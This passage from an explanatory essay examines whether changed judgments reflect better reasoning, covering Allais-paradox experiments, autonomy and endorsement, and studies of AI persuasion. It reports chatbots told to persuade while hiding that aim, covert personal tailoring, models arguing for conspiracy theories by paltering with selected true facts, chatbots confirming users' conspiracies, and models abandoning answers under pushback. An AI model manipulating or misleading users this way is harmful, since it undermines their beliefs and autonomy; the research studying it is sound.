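Savage was defending his own theory, so his conversion is weak evidence about anyone else. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky put Allais's choices to 29 people. Dietrich and colleagues report that 59% broke the sure-thing principle by giving the same answers as Savage had at lunch, and the rest followed it. Those who had broken the principle then read a defence of it by a fictional Dr S, while the others read a defence of Allais's pattern by a fictional Dr A. When everyone chose again, most people in both groups kept their answers, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive than Dr S.

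The advantage of this design is its symmetry, because people who change their answers only to oblige the researcher should do so in both directions. But a sample of 29 is too small to compare the two arguments, and the money was imaginary.

A later experiment at the University of Osnabrück in Germany repeated the test with 147 people and real money. The computer picked one of each person's 32 choices at random and paid out on it. Participants earned about €13 on average, including €5 for taking part.

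| Argument shown | People who read it | Switched to the pattern it defended |
|---|---|---|
| For the sure-thing principle | 60 | 32 (53%) |
| For Allais's pattern | 87 | 31 (36%) |

Two more people abandoned the principle for the reverse of Allais's pattern, which nobody had defended. The number who broke the principle therefore rose from 60 to 61, about 41% of the group both times.

It is hard to say which argument was more persuasive, because the answer depends on the comparison used. The two arguments produced equal numbers of converts, but the argument for the sure-thing principle had a higher conversion rate, and the difference is statistically significant. The researchers also compared only the people who moved between the principle and Allais's own pattern. Of these, 31 moved towards Allais's pattern and 16 moved to the principle. This comparison left out the other 16 converts to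 the principle, who had started with the reverse pattern. From it, the researchers concluded that Allais's argument was the more persuasive.

Counts mislead because they depend on how many people read each argument. Suppose 100 of the 147 had begun by violating the principle. At the same rates, about 53 of them would have switched to it and about 18 of the other 47 would have abandoned it, so violations would have fallen from 100 to 65. The share stayed at 41% only because similar numbers of people happened to switch in each direction.

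The rates are a fairer measure, but they are biased toward the sure-thing principle. Someone who has violated the principle will satisfy it if she changes either of her two answers, for whatever reason, while someone who has followed it reaches Allais's pattern only by changing one particular answer. If everyone had answered at random the second time, half of the violators would have followed the principle, but only a quarter of the others would have shown Allais's pattern. People clearly weren't answering at random, since 31 of the 87 moved to Allais's pattern and only two to its reverse. But no group chose again without reading an argument, so we can't tell how many of the 32 converts to the principle were just wavering.

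The experiment also tested only first answers, because each person read the case against the answer she gave first. The 32 people who adopted the sure-thing principle never read Allais's reply to it. To test the new judgment as well, the company would have to add a round. When the woman switches to B, it would show her the best case for A, and if she switches back, the best case for B again. If she always sides with the last argument she read, she hasn't settled on either answer.

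### Hearing both sides

Another solution is to show everyone both arguments. In a second experiment by Slovic and Tversky, people read both sides before choosing and then rated the arguments. On Allais's problem, most people chose in line with the sure-thing principle, yet participants rated the argument against it as more compelling. Benjamin and colleagues, who review this literature, call the result puzzling. Either participants acted on something other than the argument they rated higher, or the ratings measured how well the arguments were written.

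The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave people arguments for both sides of a wider range of reasoning problems, then posed the problems again to see which way their answers moved. They built on Slovic and Tversky's idea that the better people understand a sound principle, the more readily they accept it. If so, when people hear both sides and mostly move towards one answer, that answer is probably the better one.

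Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, found little evidence that the principle can decide between rival standards of rationality. *Normative and prescriptive implications of individual differences* (2001) objects that analysis, not consensus, justifies a standard of good reasoning. Savage would probably have agreed, because he thought of the sure-thing principle as something like a rule of logic, which stays valid even if most people reject it.

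How much other people's responses to an argument matter depends on what "better" means. If the woman's new answer is supposed to be truer, the number of people the argument converts is weak evidence, since a bad argument can be popular. If the answer is supposed to be more her own, her response once she understands both sides is what matters, and other people's responses hardly count. In that second sense, though, two raters can pass the test with opposite answers.

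### Choosing a rule before breaking it

People may give in to a researcher's argument because of the researcher's authority. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by letting people commit to a principle before they knew they would break it. They offered 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, a series of rules that could make choices for them. One was independence, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle and applies to gambles with known probabilities. It requires someone who prefers one gamble to another to still prefer it when each is mixed, in the same proportions, with a third. Participants knew that a rule that came up for payment would choose for them if they had selected it, and that otherwise they would choose for themselves.

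Most students (83%) selected the independence rule, but 75% of those who did then broke it at least once in their own choices. For each conflict, the researchers showed the student the rule and the choices side by side. The student could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. Across the 96 conflicts with independence, students changed their choices to fit the rule in 34%, dropped the rule in 16% and left the conflict as it was in 47%.

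When students settled a conflict, they sided with the rule about twice as often as with their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck read this as evidence that many violations are mistakes. To check that students weren't just obeying any rule on the screen, the researchers also offered them the opposite of each rule. One opposite rule was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Only about one student in ten selected a typical opposite rule. Across all six pairs of rules, students changed their choices to fit the original rule in 47% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 20%.

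The comparison is much less reassuring for independence alone. In the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit independence in 34% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 24%, though the second figure comes from only 29 conflicts. In a follow-up with 500 people online, both figures were 31%. If changing choices to fit an absurd rule roughly measures mere compliance, then changing them to fit independence had a diagnostic value of about 1.4 in the laboratory and 1 online, so the online changes were no evidence of better judgment. The first step, selecting a rule, was more informative, since 75% of the online group selected independence and 25% selected its opposite.

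The online group also took a cognitive reflection test, in which the obvious answers are wrong. Among people with below-average scores, 36% of conflicts ended with changed choices and 17% with a dropped rule. Among those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. This fits poorly with the idea that understanding leads to acceptance, because the more reflective people were no more likely to keep the rule than to keep their own choices. However, people who did better on questions about the instructions were more likely to select independence initially.

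Benjamin and colleagues raise a different objection, that a rule can look simple and attractive in the abstract, and this experiment didn't remind people why they might want to break it, such as the regret of losing a fortune they could have had for certain. The absurd rules don't answer this objection, because they give nobody a good reason to reject the sensible ones. Slovic and Tversky's Dr A did make the case for breaking a rule.

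### Wanting to look consistent

In their own study of retirement investments, Benjamin and colleagues used only pairs of the students' choices, with no arguments or explicit rules. Over two sessions, students revised 46.0% of their inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of the consistent ones.

The 1.9% rules out a general urge to change but not a wish to look consistent, because students whose choices were already consistent could look consistent by changing nothing. The wording may have encouraged this wish. The screen for an inconsistent pair told students that they had chosen one option in one question, "but" the other option in another. The researchers later thought that "and" would have been more neutral. They had also given matching options the same letters in both questions, which made it easy to guess which answers were supposed to agree. They suggest giving the same letters to options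 that are different. If students "corrected" those pairs as well, they would be matching labels instead of thinking about investments.

Some results count against this explanation. Someone who only wants to look consistent can settle a conflict either way, and has no reason to settle it the same way some weeks later. Students' first answers matched across the two sessions 68.1% of the time and their final answers 72.2%, so they were moving slightly towards the same preferences both times. When asked why they had revised a pair, students said in 45.7% of cases that their first choice was a mistake, which makes the revision a correction in Savage's sense. In 38.4% of cases they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted, which does not fit his definition.

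The rule that students did not move towards is more informative. In the study, an investor picks a safe or a risky investment at 35 and, after picking the risky one, faces another choice at 50. Under the rule, the choice at 50 should be the same whether or not the investor got there by turning down the safe investment. Students broke this rule in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end, but they broke each of the other five rules substantially less often by the end. They were invited to reconsider in the same way for all six. If they had been revising only to look consistent, they should have become more consistent here too, so they were probably responding to what the rules required.

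That doesn't prove they had a good reason to break this one. The researchers tested an obvious possible reason, that giving up a sure income makes people more willing to gamble afterwards, and found that about as many choices became more cautious as became bolder. Some of the remaining violations may also be a by-product of the changes students made, because changing an answer to satisfy one rule can break another.

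### Dogmatists pass too

The main objection to testing a judgment with counter-arguments is that dogmatists also resist them. A rater may keep her answer because she weighed the other side and found it unconvincing, or because she never considers opposing views.

Suppose 100 raters reach B by good judgment, and 70 of them keep it after reading the best case for A. Another 100 reach B through a slogan and read the same case. If 30 of these are dogmatists who never change their minds, and a fifth of the other 70 keep B, then 44 keep it in total. Raters who used good judgment are then about 1.6 times as likely to keep B (70 ÷ 44), so keeping it is evidence of good judgment. If 70 of the second group are dogmatists instead, 76 keep B and the ratio falls to about 0.9, which makes keeping B slight evidence of bad judgment.

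People may also leave a conflict unresolved because they are tired. Nielsen and Rehbeck's students left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts, the unresolved share rose from 33% to 65%. A researcher who counted these unresolved conflicts as judgments that had withstood a challenge might mostly be counting people who were tired.

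The company can partly separate these cases by varying the quality of the argument. It gives some of the raters who hold B a strong argument for A, and gives others an argument that is bad whichever answer is right, such as that the older patient's name comes first in the alphabet. If 30 in 100 switch after the strong argument and 5 after the bad one, the raters are responding to reasons. If 5 switch after each, they are mostly dogmatic or inattentive, and if 30 switch after each, they are going along with whatever they read. Nielsen and Rehbeck's absurd rules work similarly, and the online result for independence resembles the last pattern. But the comparison describes the group, so it can't show which of the raters who kept B had thought about it.

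Giving way isn't always a failure. A rater who drops B because the case for A contains something she hadn't considered is doing what a good judge should. Her old answer has failed the test, and the company should now test her new one. Rewarding raters for standing firm would teach them to ignore counter-arguments.

### Resisting an argument and answering it

A rater resists a counter-argument if she keeps her judgment after hearing it, and answers it if she can say what is wrong with it or what outweighs it. Nearly all the experiments on Allais's gambles measured only resistance. Benjamin and colleagues came closer to measuring whether people could answer the argument, by asking students why they wanted to keep two inconsistent choices. In 56.8% of cases, the students replied that the situations were different enough, and in 24.9% that some options were equally good to them, so it didn't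 matter which they chose. The first reply could be the start of an answer, but students picked it from a list and didn't have to say what the difference was.

Asking for an explanation isn't enough either, given how readily people defended AI responses they had in fact rejected. A better test takes the explanation seriously and checks what follows from it:

1. The woman has chosen B, the younger patient. The company shows her the argument that a place in the queue is a kind of promise.
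2. She restates the argument, and someone who believes it confirms that she has got it right.
3. She says why she still prefers B. Perhaps she thinks a promise can give way when another patient would gain many more years of life.
4. The company gives her new cases in which the younger patient would gain 15 years more than the older one, then five, then one.

If her explanation is the real basis for her choice, then as the gain shrinks she should at some point switch to the patient who has waited longest. If she still favours the younger patient when the gain is one year, she is choosing for some other reason, such as a feeling that the young matter more. She may be able to defend that too, but it is a different view, and it hasn't yet been tested against the argument about promises. Dogmatists will find this test harder to pass than one that only requires them to resist counter-arguments,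 because they must describe the other side fairly and then accept the consequences of their own reply.

Two people can both pass even this test, each answering the other's argument, and still disagree about Gamble 4. Savage could explain why the gamble had attracted him and why he thought he should follow the sure-thing principle instead. A defender of Allais could restate the principle accurately and reply that it ignores regret, since holding ticket 1 is much worse for someone who has just turned down a certain $500,000 than for someone who was probably going to win nothing anyway. She could then show that in other cases, too, she avoids risk when a sure gain is on offer and takes it when none is.

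## Whether people endorse how they were changed

Savage knew what had changed his answer and approved of how it happened. The table had made him see the gambles differently, and he trusted it more than Allais's wording. The company could likewise tell the woman what it did to change her mind and ask whether she accepts that. If she does, her new answer is more plausibly her own, even if someone equally thoughtful chose the opposite.

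The idea comes from philosophical work on autonomy, or governing oneself. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A man addicted to a drug may take it because he wants it, while wishing he acted on a different desire. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. On this view, the woman's preference for B is her own if she wants it to be the one she acts on.

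Critics ask what it means to identify with a desire in this way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains, it could mean just acknowledging the desire as part of oneself, but an addict can do that with a craving. It could also mean approving of the desire, but people have many traits that are truly theirs without approving of them. The company would face the same ambiguity when wording its survey, because the woman could answer "Is this your view?" and "Are you glad to hold this view?" differently.

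John Christman proposed looking at the history of a desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions of his 1991 account, which amount to the following:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
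3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

A person can be happy with a result and still object to how it came about. She may love playing the piano, for example, and hate the way her teacher drilled her. The company therefore has to ask about the process separately from the result. It also has to tell people what the process was, because if they have to reconstruct it themselves, they may approve of one that never happened. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* discusses the worry that this kind of reflection requires more self-knowledge than most people have. Wu's experiment with swapped AI responses suggests that the worry is serious.

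Sunstein uses a simpler standard for nudges, which are small changes in how options are presented, such as moving the fruit to the front of a cafeteria counter. He and the economist Richard Thaler say a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard is easy to apply when someone wants to eat better and keeps forgetting. But Sunstein accepts that it may not be enough to judge a nudge when people would be content with whichever option they were led to. Someone who takes whatever is nearest may be as pleased with cake as with fruit.

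### Before or after, informed or not

Whose judgment counts also depends on when the company asks and what the woman knows at the time.

| | She doesn't know how the procedure works | She knows how it works |
|---|---|---|
| **Before** | She agrees to spend ten minutes discussing kidney transplants. | She reads the chatbot's instructions and agrees to talk to it. |
| **After** | She gives the conversation a good rating. | She reads the instructions and the transcript, and stands by her new answer. |

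Approval from people who don't know how they were changed is the easiest kind to collect and the least informative. People who agree to a discussion haven't necessarily agreed to hear only one side of it, and they may give a chatbot a good rating only because it was pleasant.

If a person gives informed approval beforehand, the procedure hasn't yet had a chance to influence her, but she has to judge it without knowing what she would learn from it. A man who refuses to meet his daughter's fiancé because he suspects he would come to like him is protecting a prejudice. If she gives informed approval afterwards, she knows what she learned, but the procedure has changed the mind she judges it with. Carlsmith's altruist, for example, would condemn the novel before reading it and praise it afterwards.

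Requiring both kinds of informed approval would exclude the novel, which seems right, but it would also exclude the meeting with the fiancé, which doesn't seem right. A more forgiving rule would require people to approve beforehand of the kind of procedure instead of the particular conclusion. The father may accept that people should meet someone before judging him, even though he dreads where that would lead in this case.

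### Influence that brings its own approval

Suppose that in ten minutes a chatbot moves the woman from A to B by dwelling on everything the younger patient would miss, and also convinces her that clear moral thinkers let such descriptions guide them. The company then shows her the transcript and the chatbot's instructions, and she approves of all of it. A second chatbot moves a man from B to A by dwelling on the misery of dialysis. It teaches him the same lesson about moral thinking, and he approves too.

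If 90% of people approve whichever way the chatbot pushes them, their approval has a diagnostic value of 1, meaning it doesn't help to tell a good change from a bad one. The philosophical version of this objection is that manipulation can taint a person's judgments about her desires as easily as the desires themselves. Checking those judgments against higher-order ones leads to an infinite regress, because the judgments at each level can be tainted too.

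Christman's second condition is meant to stop this regress by discounting approval given while something is inhibiting the person's self-reflection. It deals well with drugs, exhaustion and the cult that made Elsa love jazz. It is less clear that it covers the chatbot, which left the woman able to reflect but changed what she counts as a good reason. To say that the chatbot inhibited her reflection, we need an independent view of which reasons are good, and relying on her approval was supposed to make that unnecessary.

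Another reply is to vary the conditions under which she reflects. In later work, Christman asks whether a person would feel alienated from a trait after sustained reflection, under various conditions, on how it developed. The company could ask the woman again a week later, in a different mood, or after she has talked to someone who dislikes the chatbot's method. Approval that depends on the chatbot's recent encouragement might then disappear. But if the chatbot had influenced her thoroughly enough, she would approve every time.

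The company could also describe the procedure to a random group of raters who haven't been through it, without saying which answer it favours, and ask whether they would accept a change of mind produced that way. The procedure wouldn't have shaped these raters' judgment of it, but they also wouldn't know what the woman learned.

A defender of endorsement can fairly object to requiring standards free of outside influence, since everyone learned theirs from somewhere. Parents and teachers taught the woman what counts as a good reason long before the chatbot did, and nobody discards all her judgments for that reason. But this doesn't show that her approval is worth much when a single conversation produced both her new view and the standard for judging it.

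Disapproval is more informative than approval, because a person who disapproves does so despite any approval the influence instilled. Suppose 95 of 100 people whose judgment improved approve of how it happened, as do 80 of 100 people who were merely influenced. If the odds that a person's judgment improved start out even, her approval raises them only to about 1.2 to 1. Her disapproval lowers them to 1 to 4, since 5 people in the first group and 20 in the second disapprove. The company could reasonably discard a new answer when the person objects to how she came to it, without treating her approval as proof that the answer is better.

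### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested how much influence depends on ignorance by removing that ignorance. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British adults each rated a policy, chatted with an AI system that argued for it, and rated the policy again. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. The researchers chose 60 policies on which people had been relatively easy to persuade in an earlier experiment.

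One group received no notice. A second saw a label before and during the chat identifying the chatbot as AI. A third saw the same label and a warning that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion. The warning named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its main instructions and disclosed that it had been told to hide its aim. The chatbot had no information about which notice, if any, a participant had seen.

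Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 with the full warning. The label probably made no difference because 98% of people in the group without one already knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot. The warning gave people new information and cut the shift roughly in half. Only 79% of the warned group correctly recalled the warning at the end, so the effect may be larger among people who took it in. Allowing for this, the researchers estimate a reduction in the shift of about 8.6 points among those people.

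There is some reason to call the lost half of the effect manipulation and the remaining half honest persuasion. The lost half failed Breakey's sunlight test because it disappeared once people knew about the method. People who saw the warning also rated the conversation as more manipulative, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale.

However, the warning may have halved the effect because people distrust anyone who announces that they want to persuade them. The chatbot's arguments were no worse for the people who had been warned. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used language models to check its claims against web sources and rated 95.7% of them as accurate. If those facts justified a shift of 12.6 points, the warning made people underreact to good evidence. A doctor may also be less persuasive if she announces that she wants to talk a patient out of smoking, but that wouldn't mean half of her usual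 advice is manipulation.

Some of the discount was probably reasonable, though. The typical conversation contained seven factual claims. Suppose 40 facts bear on a policy, half of them favourable. A neutral source that picked seven at random would pick only favourable ones less than once in a hundred tries, so hearing seven favourable facts from it would be striking. An advocate can find seven for almost any policy. Someone who learns that the chatbot was an advocate should therefore give its selection of facts less weight, even if every fact is true.

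Participants' behaviour fits this explanation. Those who saw the warning reported looking harder for flaws and counter-arguments, and 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. They didn't report significantly more anger, and they stayed in the conversation slightly longer. But the researchers asked about counter-arguing after people had given their final opinions, so being unconvinced may have led some to remember arguing back.

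The experiment can't settle how much of the discount was reasonable, because the warning combined three pieces of information. One, that the chatbot wants to persuade, is a reason to allow for one-sidedness. Another, that it has orders to hide this, is a reason to distrust its honesty in general. Another experiment could warn people only about the aim to persuade, and use two chatbots, one giving a slanted case and the other a fair summary that happens to support the policy. Suppose each moves people 12 points without a warning. If the warning cuts the effect of the slanted case to 4 points but that of the fair summary only to 11, people are using it to correct for selective evidence. If both effects fall to 6, people are discounting anyone who admits to an aim.

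The 6.3 points that remained don't measure endorsed change either. No group answered twice without talking to the chatbot, so part of the rise in every group could come from repeating the question. People can also give way to an influence they know about and dislike, as they do with guilt trips. Participants' ratings of whether this was an acceptable way to campaign are more direct evidence. On a seven-point scale, the average was about 4.9 without a notice and 4.5 with the full warning, so people who knew what the chatbot was doing were still slightly more inclined to accept it than not. But they were judging the campaign, not their own change of mind. To find out whether they endorsed that change, the researchers could have shown everyone the instructions at the end and asked for their opinion of the policy a third time.

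### When approval misses the influence

Most companies collect only ratings, which may have little to do with how far a conversation changed someone's preferences. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI system and rank them again. The researchers chose stocks that reasonable people could put in any order. They rotated through the six possible rankings when assigning the system one to argue for, so moving towards it was no sign of better judgment.

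For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to facts about their lives and values, such as their job, income or household, while keeping the evidence and the order of the arguments the same. This increased the share of people who changed their ranking, from 35.0% to 59.2%, and people also moved further towards the AI's ranking. Separately, the researchers had the AI match its way of speaking to some participants' personalities, which had no clear effect on their decisions.

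People who received the personal arguments recognised the tailoring and said the AI had influenced them more. Yet their ratings of the AI didn't differ detectably from the other group's on any of seven measures, including the quality and correctness of its answers, trust in it and willingness to use it again. With 120 people in each group, the study could have missed small differences. Still, those ratings alone wouldn't have shown that one version was changing far more decisions than the other. Participants whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved more towards it, but judged its advice less correct.

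The tailoring could be innocent, since an investor close to retirement has good reason to care about risk, but the AI used the same kinds of personal facts to support whichever ranking it had been assigned. The change may also have been shallow. Personal arguments made no detectable difference to how likely people said they were to invest in each stock, so the arguments may mainly have reordered stocks that people already considered nearly equal. Rahman and colleagues question whether awareness of influence is enough to protect people's autonomy, and their results give good reason to doubt that it is. With covert influence of the kind Velez and colleagues tested, people aren't even aware of being influenced.

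Ratings from ordinary use show the same pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025, for three risks: that a user would come to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgments that weren't really theirs, or act against their own values. The study calls a conversation with any of these risks potentially disempowering. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

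The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, so the result doesn't show that users wanted to be misled. But a company training its chatbot on those ratings wouldn't be steering it away from such conversations, much as rewarding satisfaction failed to protect the simulated shoppers in the experiment by Liang and colleagues.

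Some conversations showed signs of actual harm. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Some came to believe in elaborate conspiracies after the chatbot confirmed their suspicions, and most of them expressed continued belief instead of regret. The circularity objection applies here because these users were judging the conversation by the beliefs it had given them.

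Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values or taken on judgments that weren't theirs. Some had sent a partner a message the chatbot wrote and then complained that "it wasn't me". The low ratings are weak evidence that people can reject an influence once they see where it led, because Sharma and colleagues identified these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, which almost guaranteed low ratings. People who acted against their values but never noticed, or never came back to say so, weren't counted.

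### Asking whether a change was a gain in wisdom

A rating of a conversation is weak evidence of whether the user's values improved. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried to measure that more directly in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They tested their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, on 500 people representative of the American public.

1. A participant picks a difficult request to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do.
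2. An AI interviewer asks what the chatbot should consider in replying. If the participant answers with a slogan, the interviewer asks what they pay attention to in choices of their own.
3. The interviewer turns the answers into a card that describes one value as a list of things to attend to.
4. GPT-4 writes short stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. Other participants say whether the person became wiser, did not, or they aren't sure.
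5. If a majority says yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second. An algorithm first used to rank web pages then finds the values that come out on top, giving more weight to arrows from values that themselves rank highly.

Here, a new value is "wiser" than the old one if it makes the old one unnecessary, either by clarifying what was important about it or by balancing it against something else. For example, a rater who favours strictly following the queue might come to think that what matters is that no patient suffers for having waited. This change is a gain in wisdom if the new value captures everything she cared about in the old one, but not if she has just started caring about something different.

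This avoids part of the circularity problem, because the people who approve of a change haven't undergone it. The method also gave some weight to experience. On the abortion question, the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion rose towards the top as the graph grew, but fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

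The greater difficulty is that participants judged changes in fictional stories, which the researchers had GPT-4 write so that the changes looked like gains in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. The finished graph had 100 arrows and only one small loop, in which following the arrows leads back to the starting value. That could mean that people share a sense of which values are wiser, or that they went along with GPT-4's judgment, since GPT-4 chose which values to pair.

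Participants liked the process, and 89% said their value's position was fair after seeing it next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. But in the stock experiment, this kind of approval did not reveal that people had been influenced. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later paper that recommends the method, cites the same results and adds no new trial.

A better test would include each story in both directions. The company could describe a rater who moves from A to B because she comes to see how many years the younger patient would lose, and another who moves from B to A because she comes to see the queue as a promise. It would have the same writer make both stories equally persuasive, then show each reader one of them at random. If 70% of readers call the first change a gain in wisdom and 30% say so of the second, they are judging the values, whereas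 70% approval of each would mean they are judging the writing. Real changes would be better still, and Klingefjord and colleagues suggest eventually replacing the invented stories with ones from users' own conversations. Readers would then need to know what the chatbot said to bring about each change and what it left out.

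## Whether the procedure favours true conclusions over false ones

The company can test the chatbot in its reflection procedure the same way, by having it argue for the true answer with some people and for a false one with others. If the chatbot persuades people of true answers more easily than false ones, the procedure has a truth asymmetry, and a change of mind it produces is more likely to be an improvement. The test requires questions with known answers, so the company can't run it on the kidney question.

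### Two rates and a starting point

Let c be the share of mistaken people who switch to the truth, and e the share of correct people who switch to error. If a share p of people are right at the start, the share who are right afterwards is

later accuracy = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)c.

The first term is the share of people who were right and stayed right, and the second is the share who corrected a mistake. Accuracy rises only if the corrections, (1 − p)c, outnumber the new errors, pe. This happens only when c/e exceeds p/(1 − p), the odds that a person was right to begin with.

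Suppose 40% of people who start with a wrong answer switch to the right one (c = 0.40), and 15% of people who start with the right answer switch to a wrong one (e = 0.15). On a hard question, 40 people in 100 start out right. Of the 60 who start out wrong, 24 switch to the right answer, while 6 of the 40 who start out right switch to a wrong one. Accuracy rises from 40% to 58%, and 80% of the switches are corrections. On an easy question, 80 people in 100 start out right. Of the 20 who start out wrong, 8 switch to the right answer, while 12 of the 80 who start out right switch to a wrong one. Accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, and only 40% of the switches are corrections.

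The same procedure can therefore raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones, even though mistaken people change their answers more readily than correct ones on both. With these rates, it lowers accuracy whenever more than c/(c + e), or about 73%, of people start out right. The rates may also depend on the question. If people defend easy answers better, so that e is only 0.05, accuracy on the easy question rises to 84%. The company should therefore measure both rates separately for easy and hard questions.

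The difference between c, the share of wrong conclusions a procedure corrects, and e, the share of right ones it overturns, doesn't show whether the procedure improves accuracy. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), which studied how language models respond when a user disputes their answers, reports c − e as a correction rate. A casually assertive objection changed the models' answers 84.5% of the time, including both right and wrong answers. Suppose 70% of people start out right. A procedure that corrects 90% of wrong conclusions and overturns 60% of right ones lowers accuracy to 55%, while one that corrects 35% and overturns 5% raises it to 77%, even though c − e is 0.30 for both.

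### One chatbot for and against a conspiracy theory

The largest direct test is by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75 and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory.

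The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The model raised belief in the theory by 13.7 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar effects. On average, there was no sign that true conclusions had an advantage over false ones.

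Large shifts, however, were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory. In that case, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more in the intended direction, at least twice the share who did so when it argued in favour. Misleading conversations more often produced small shifts. It may be easier to convince someone that a theory has some merit than to make them certain of it, whereas one decisive fact can be enough to make them drop it.

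The design could hide a modest asymmetry. No group answered twice without hearing arguments, so if people drifted 2 points towards disbelief on their own, the chatbot's real effects would be 15.7 points upwards and 10.1 downwards. If they drifted the same amount towards belief, the real effects would favour the truth. Participants also chose the theories, which included the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Costello and colleagues accept that not all conspiracy theories are false, and any true ones would make the comparison less clear.

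Participants' ratings do not suggest that people reliably notice when a chatbot is misleading them. In the first two experiments, people who talked to the misleading chatbot rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than others rated the case against the theories, and their trust in AI rose more. When the researchers pooled all four experiments and kept only conversations in which the chatbot followed its instructions, a combined rating was 0.23 standard deviations higher for the chatbots that argued against the theories. The direction of the difference is therefore uncertain.

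A correction reversed the damage. After each misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a new chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to nearly 6 points below its starting level. In the fourth, people who had heard the case against the theory also received a correction, and the original effect persisted. Persuasion followed by correction therefore favoured the truth, even though persuasion alone did not. But the second chatbot had the whole transcript and was told to look for falsehoods. Learning that they had been deceived also gave participants a strong hint about which way to revise their answers.

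### Asymmetry in the persuader

The fourth experiment used four leading models of the time with their ordinary safeguards. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for a theory and lowered it by 17 to 25 when told to argue against it. The fourth, GPT-5.2, usually disobeyed the instruction to mislead. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of those conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

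A company that tested only GPT-5.2 would find a strong advantage for true conclusions, but most of it would come from which claims the model would argue for. That selectivity helps when the model is right about what is true, but it offers no protection when the model is mistaken, because it would then argue for the error as readily as for a true claim. To find out whether listeners can tell true claims from false ones, the company needs a persuader that argues equally hard for both.

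The experiment also found an asymmetry in what people would say in public. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would publicly support a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard the case against it. It rose by only 4 to 9 points after the three obedient models argued for a theory, and none of these increases was statistically significant. People may have been more careful about the truth when others could see their answer, or more careful about their reputations. A company that collected public answers could find an asymmetry that doesn't exist in its raters' private beliefs.

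### True parts and a false whole

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This instruction made the model more persuasive against a conspiracy theory than for it. The model still lowered belief by about 11 points, but it raised belief by only 4.6, down from about 12.

Part of the reason is that the model couldn't always make a case from accurate claims. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory, it failed to, and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, the misleading effect was still 64% as large as it had been without the rule.

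The rest was mostly paltering, which means misleading someone with selected true statements. Suppose a woman thinks a theory is as likely to be true as false. A chatbot tells her three true facts, each twice as likely to hold if the theory is true. If the facts are independent, her odds should rise to 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1. The chatbot leaves out three other facts, each four times as likely to hold if the theory is false. All six together would give odds of 8 to 64, or 1 to 8. She ends up 89% confident in the theory when all six facts would justify only 11%, and a fact-checker would find nothing false in the transcript.

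Consistent with this, in the quarter of misleading conversations whose claims were most accurate, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, close to the overall averages. The company therefore has to check whether the claims together give a fair impression of the evidence, which is much harder when nobody knows the right conclusion.

### Whether people can tell strong arguments from weak ones

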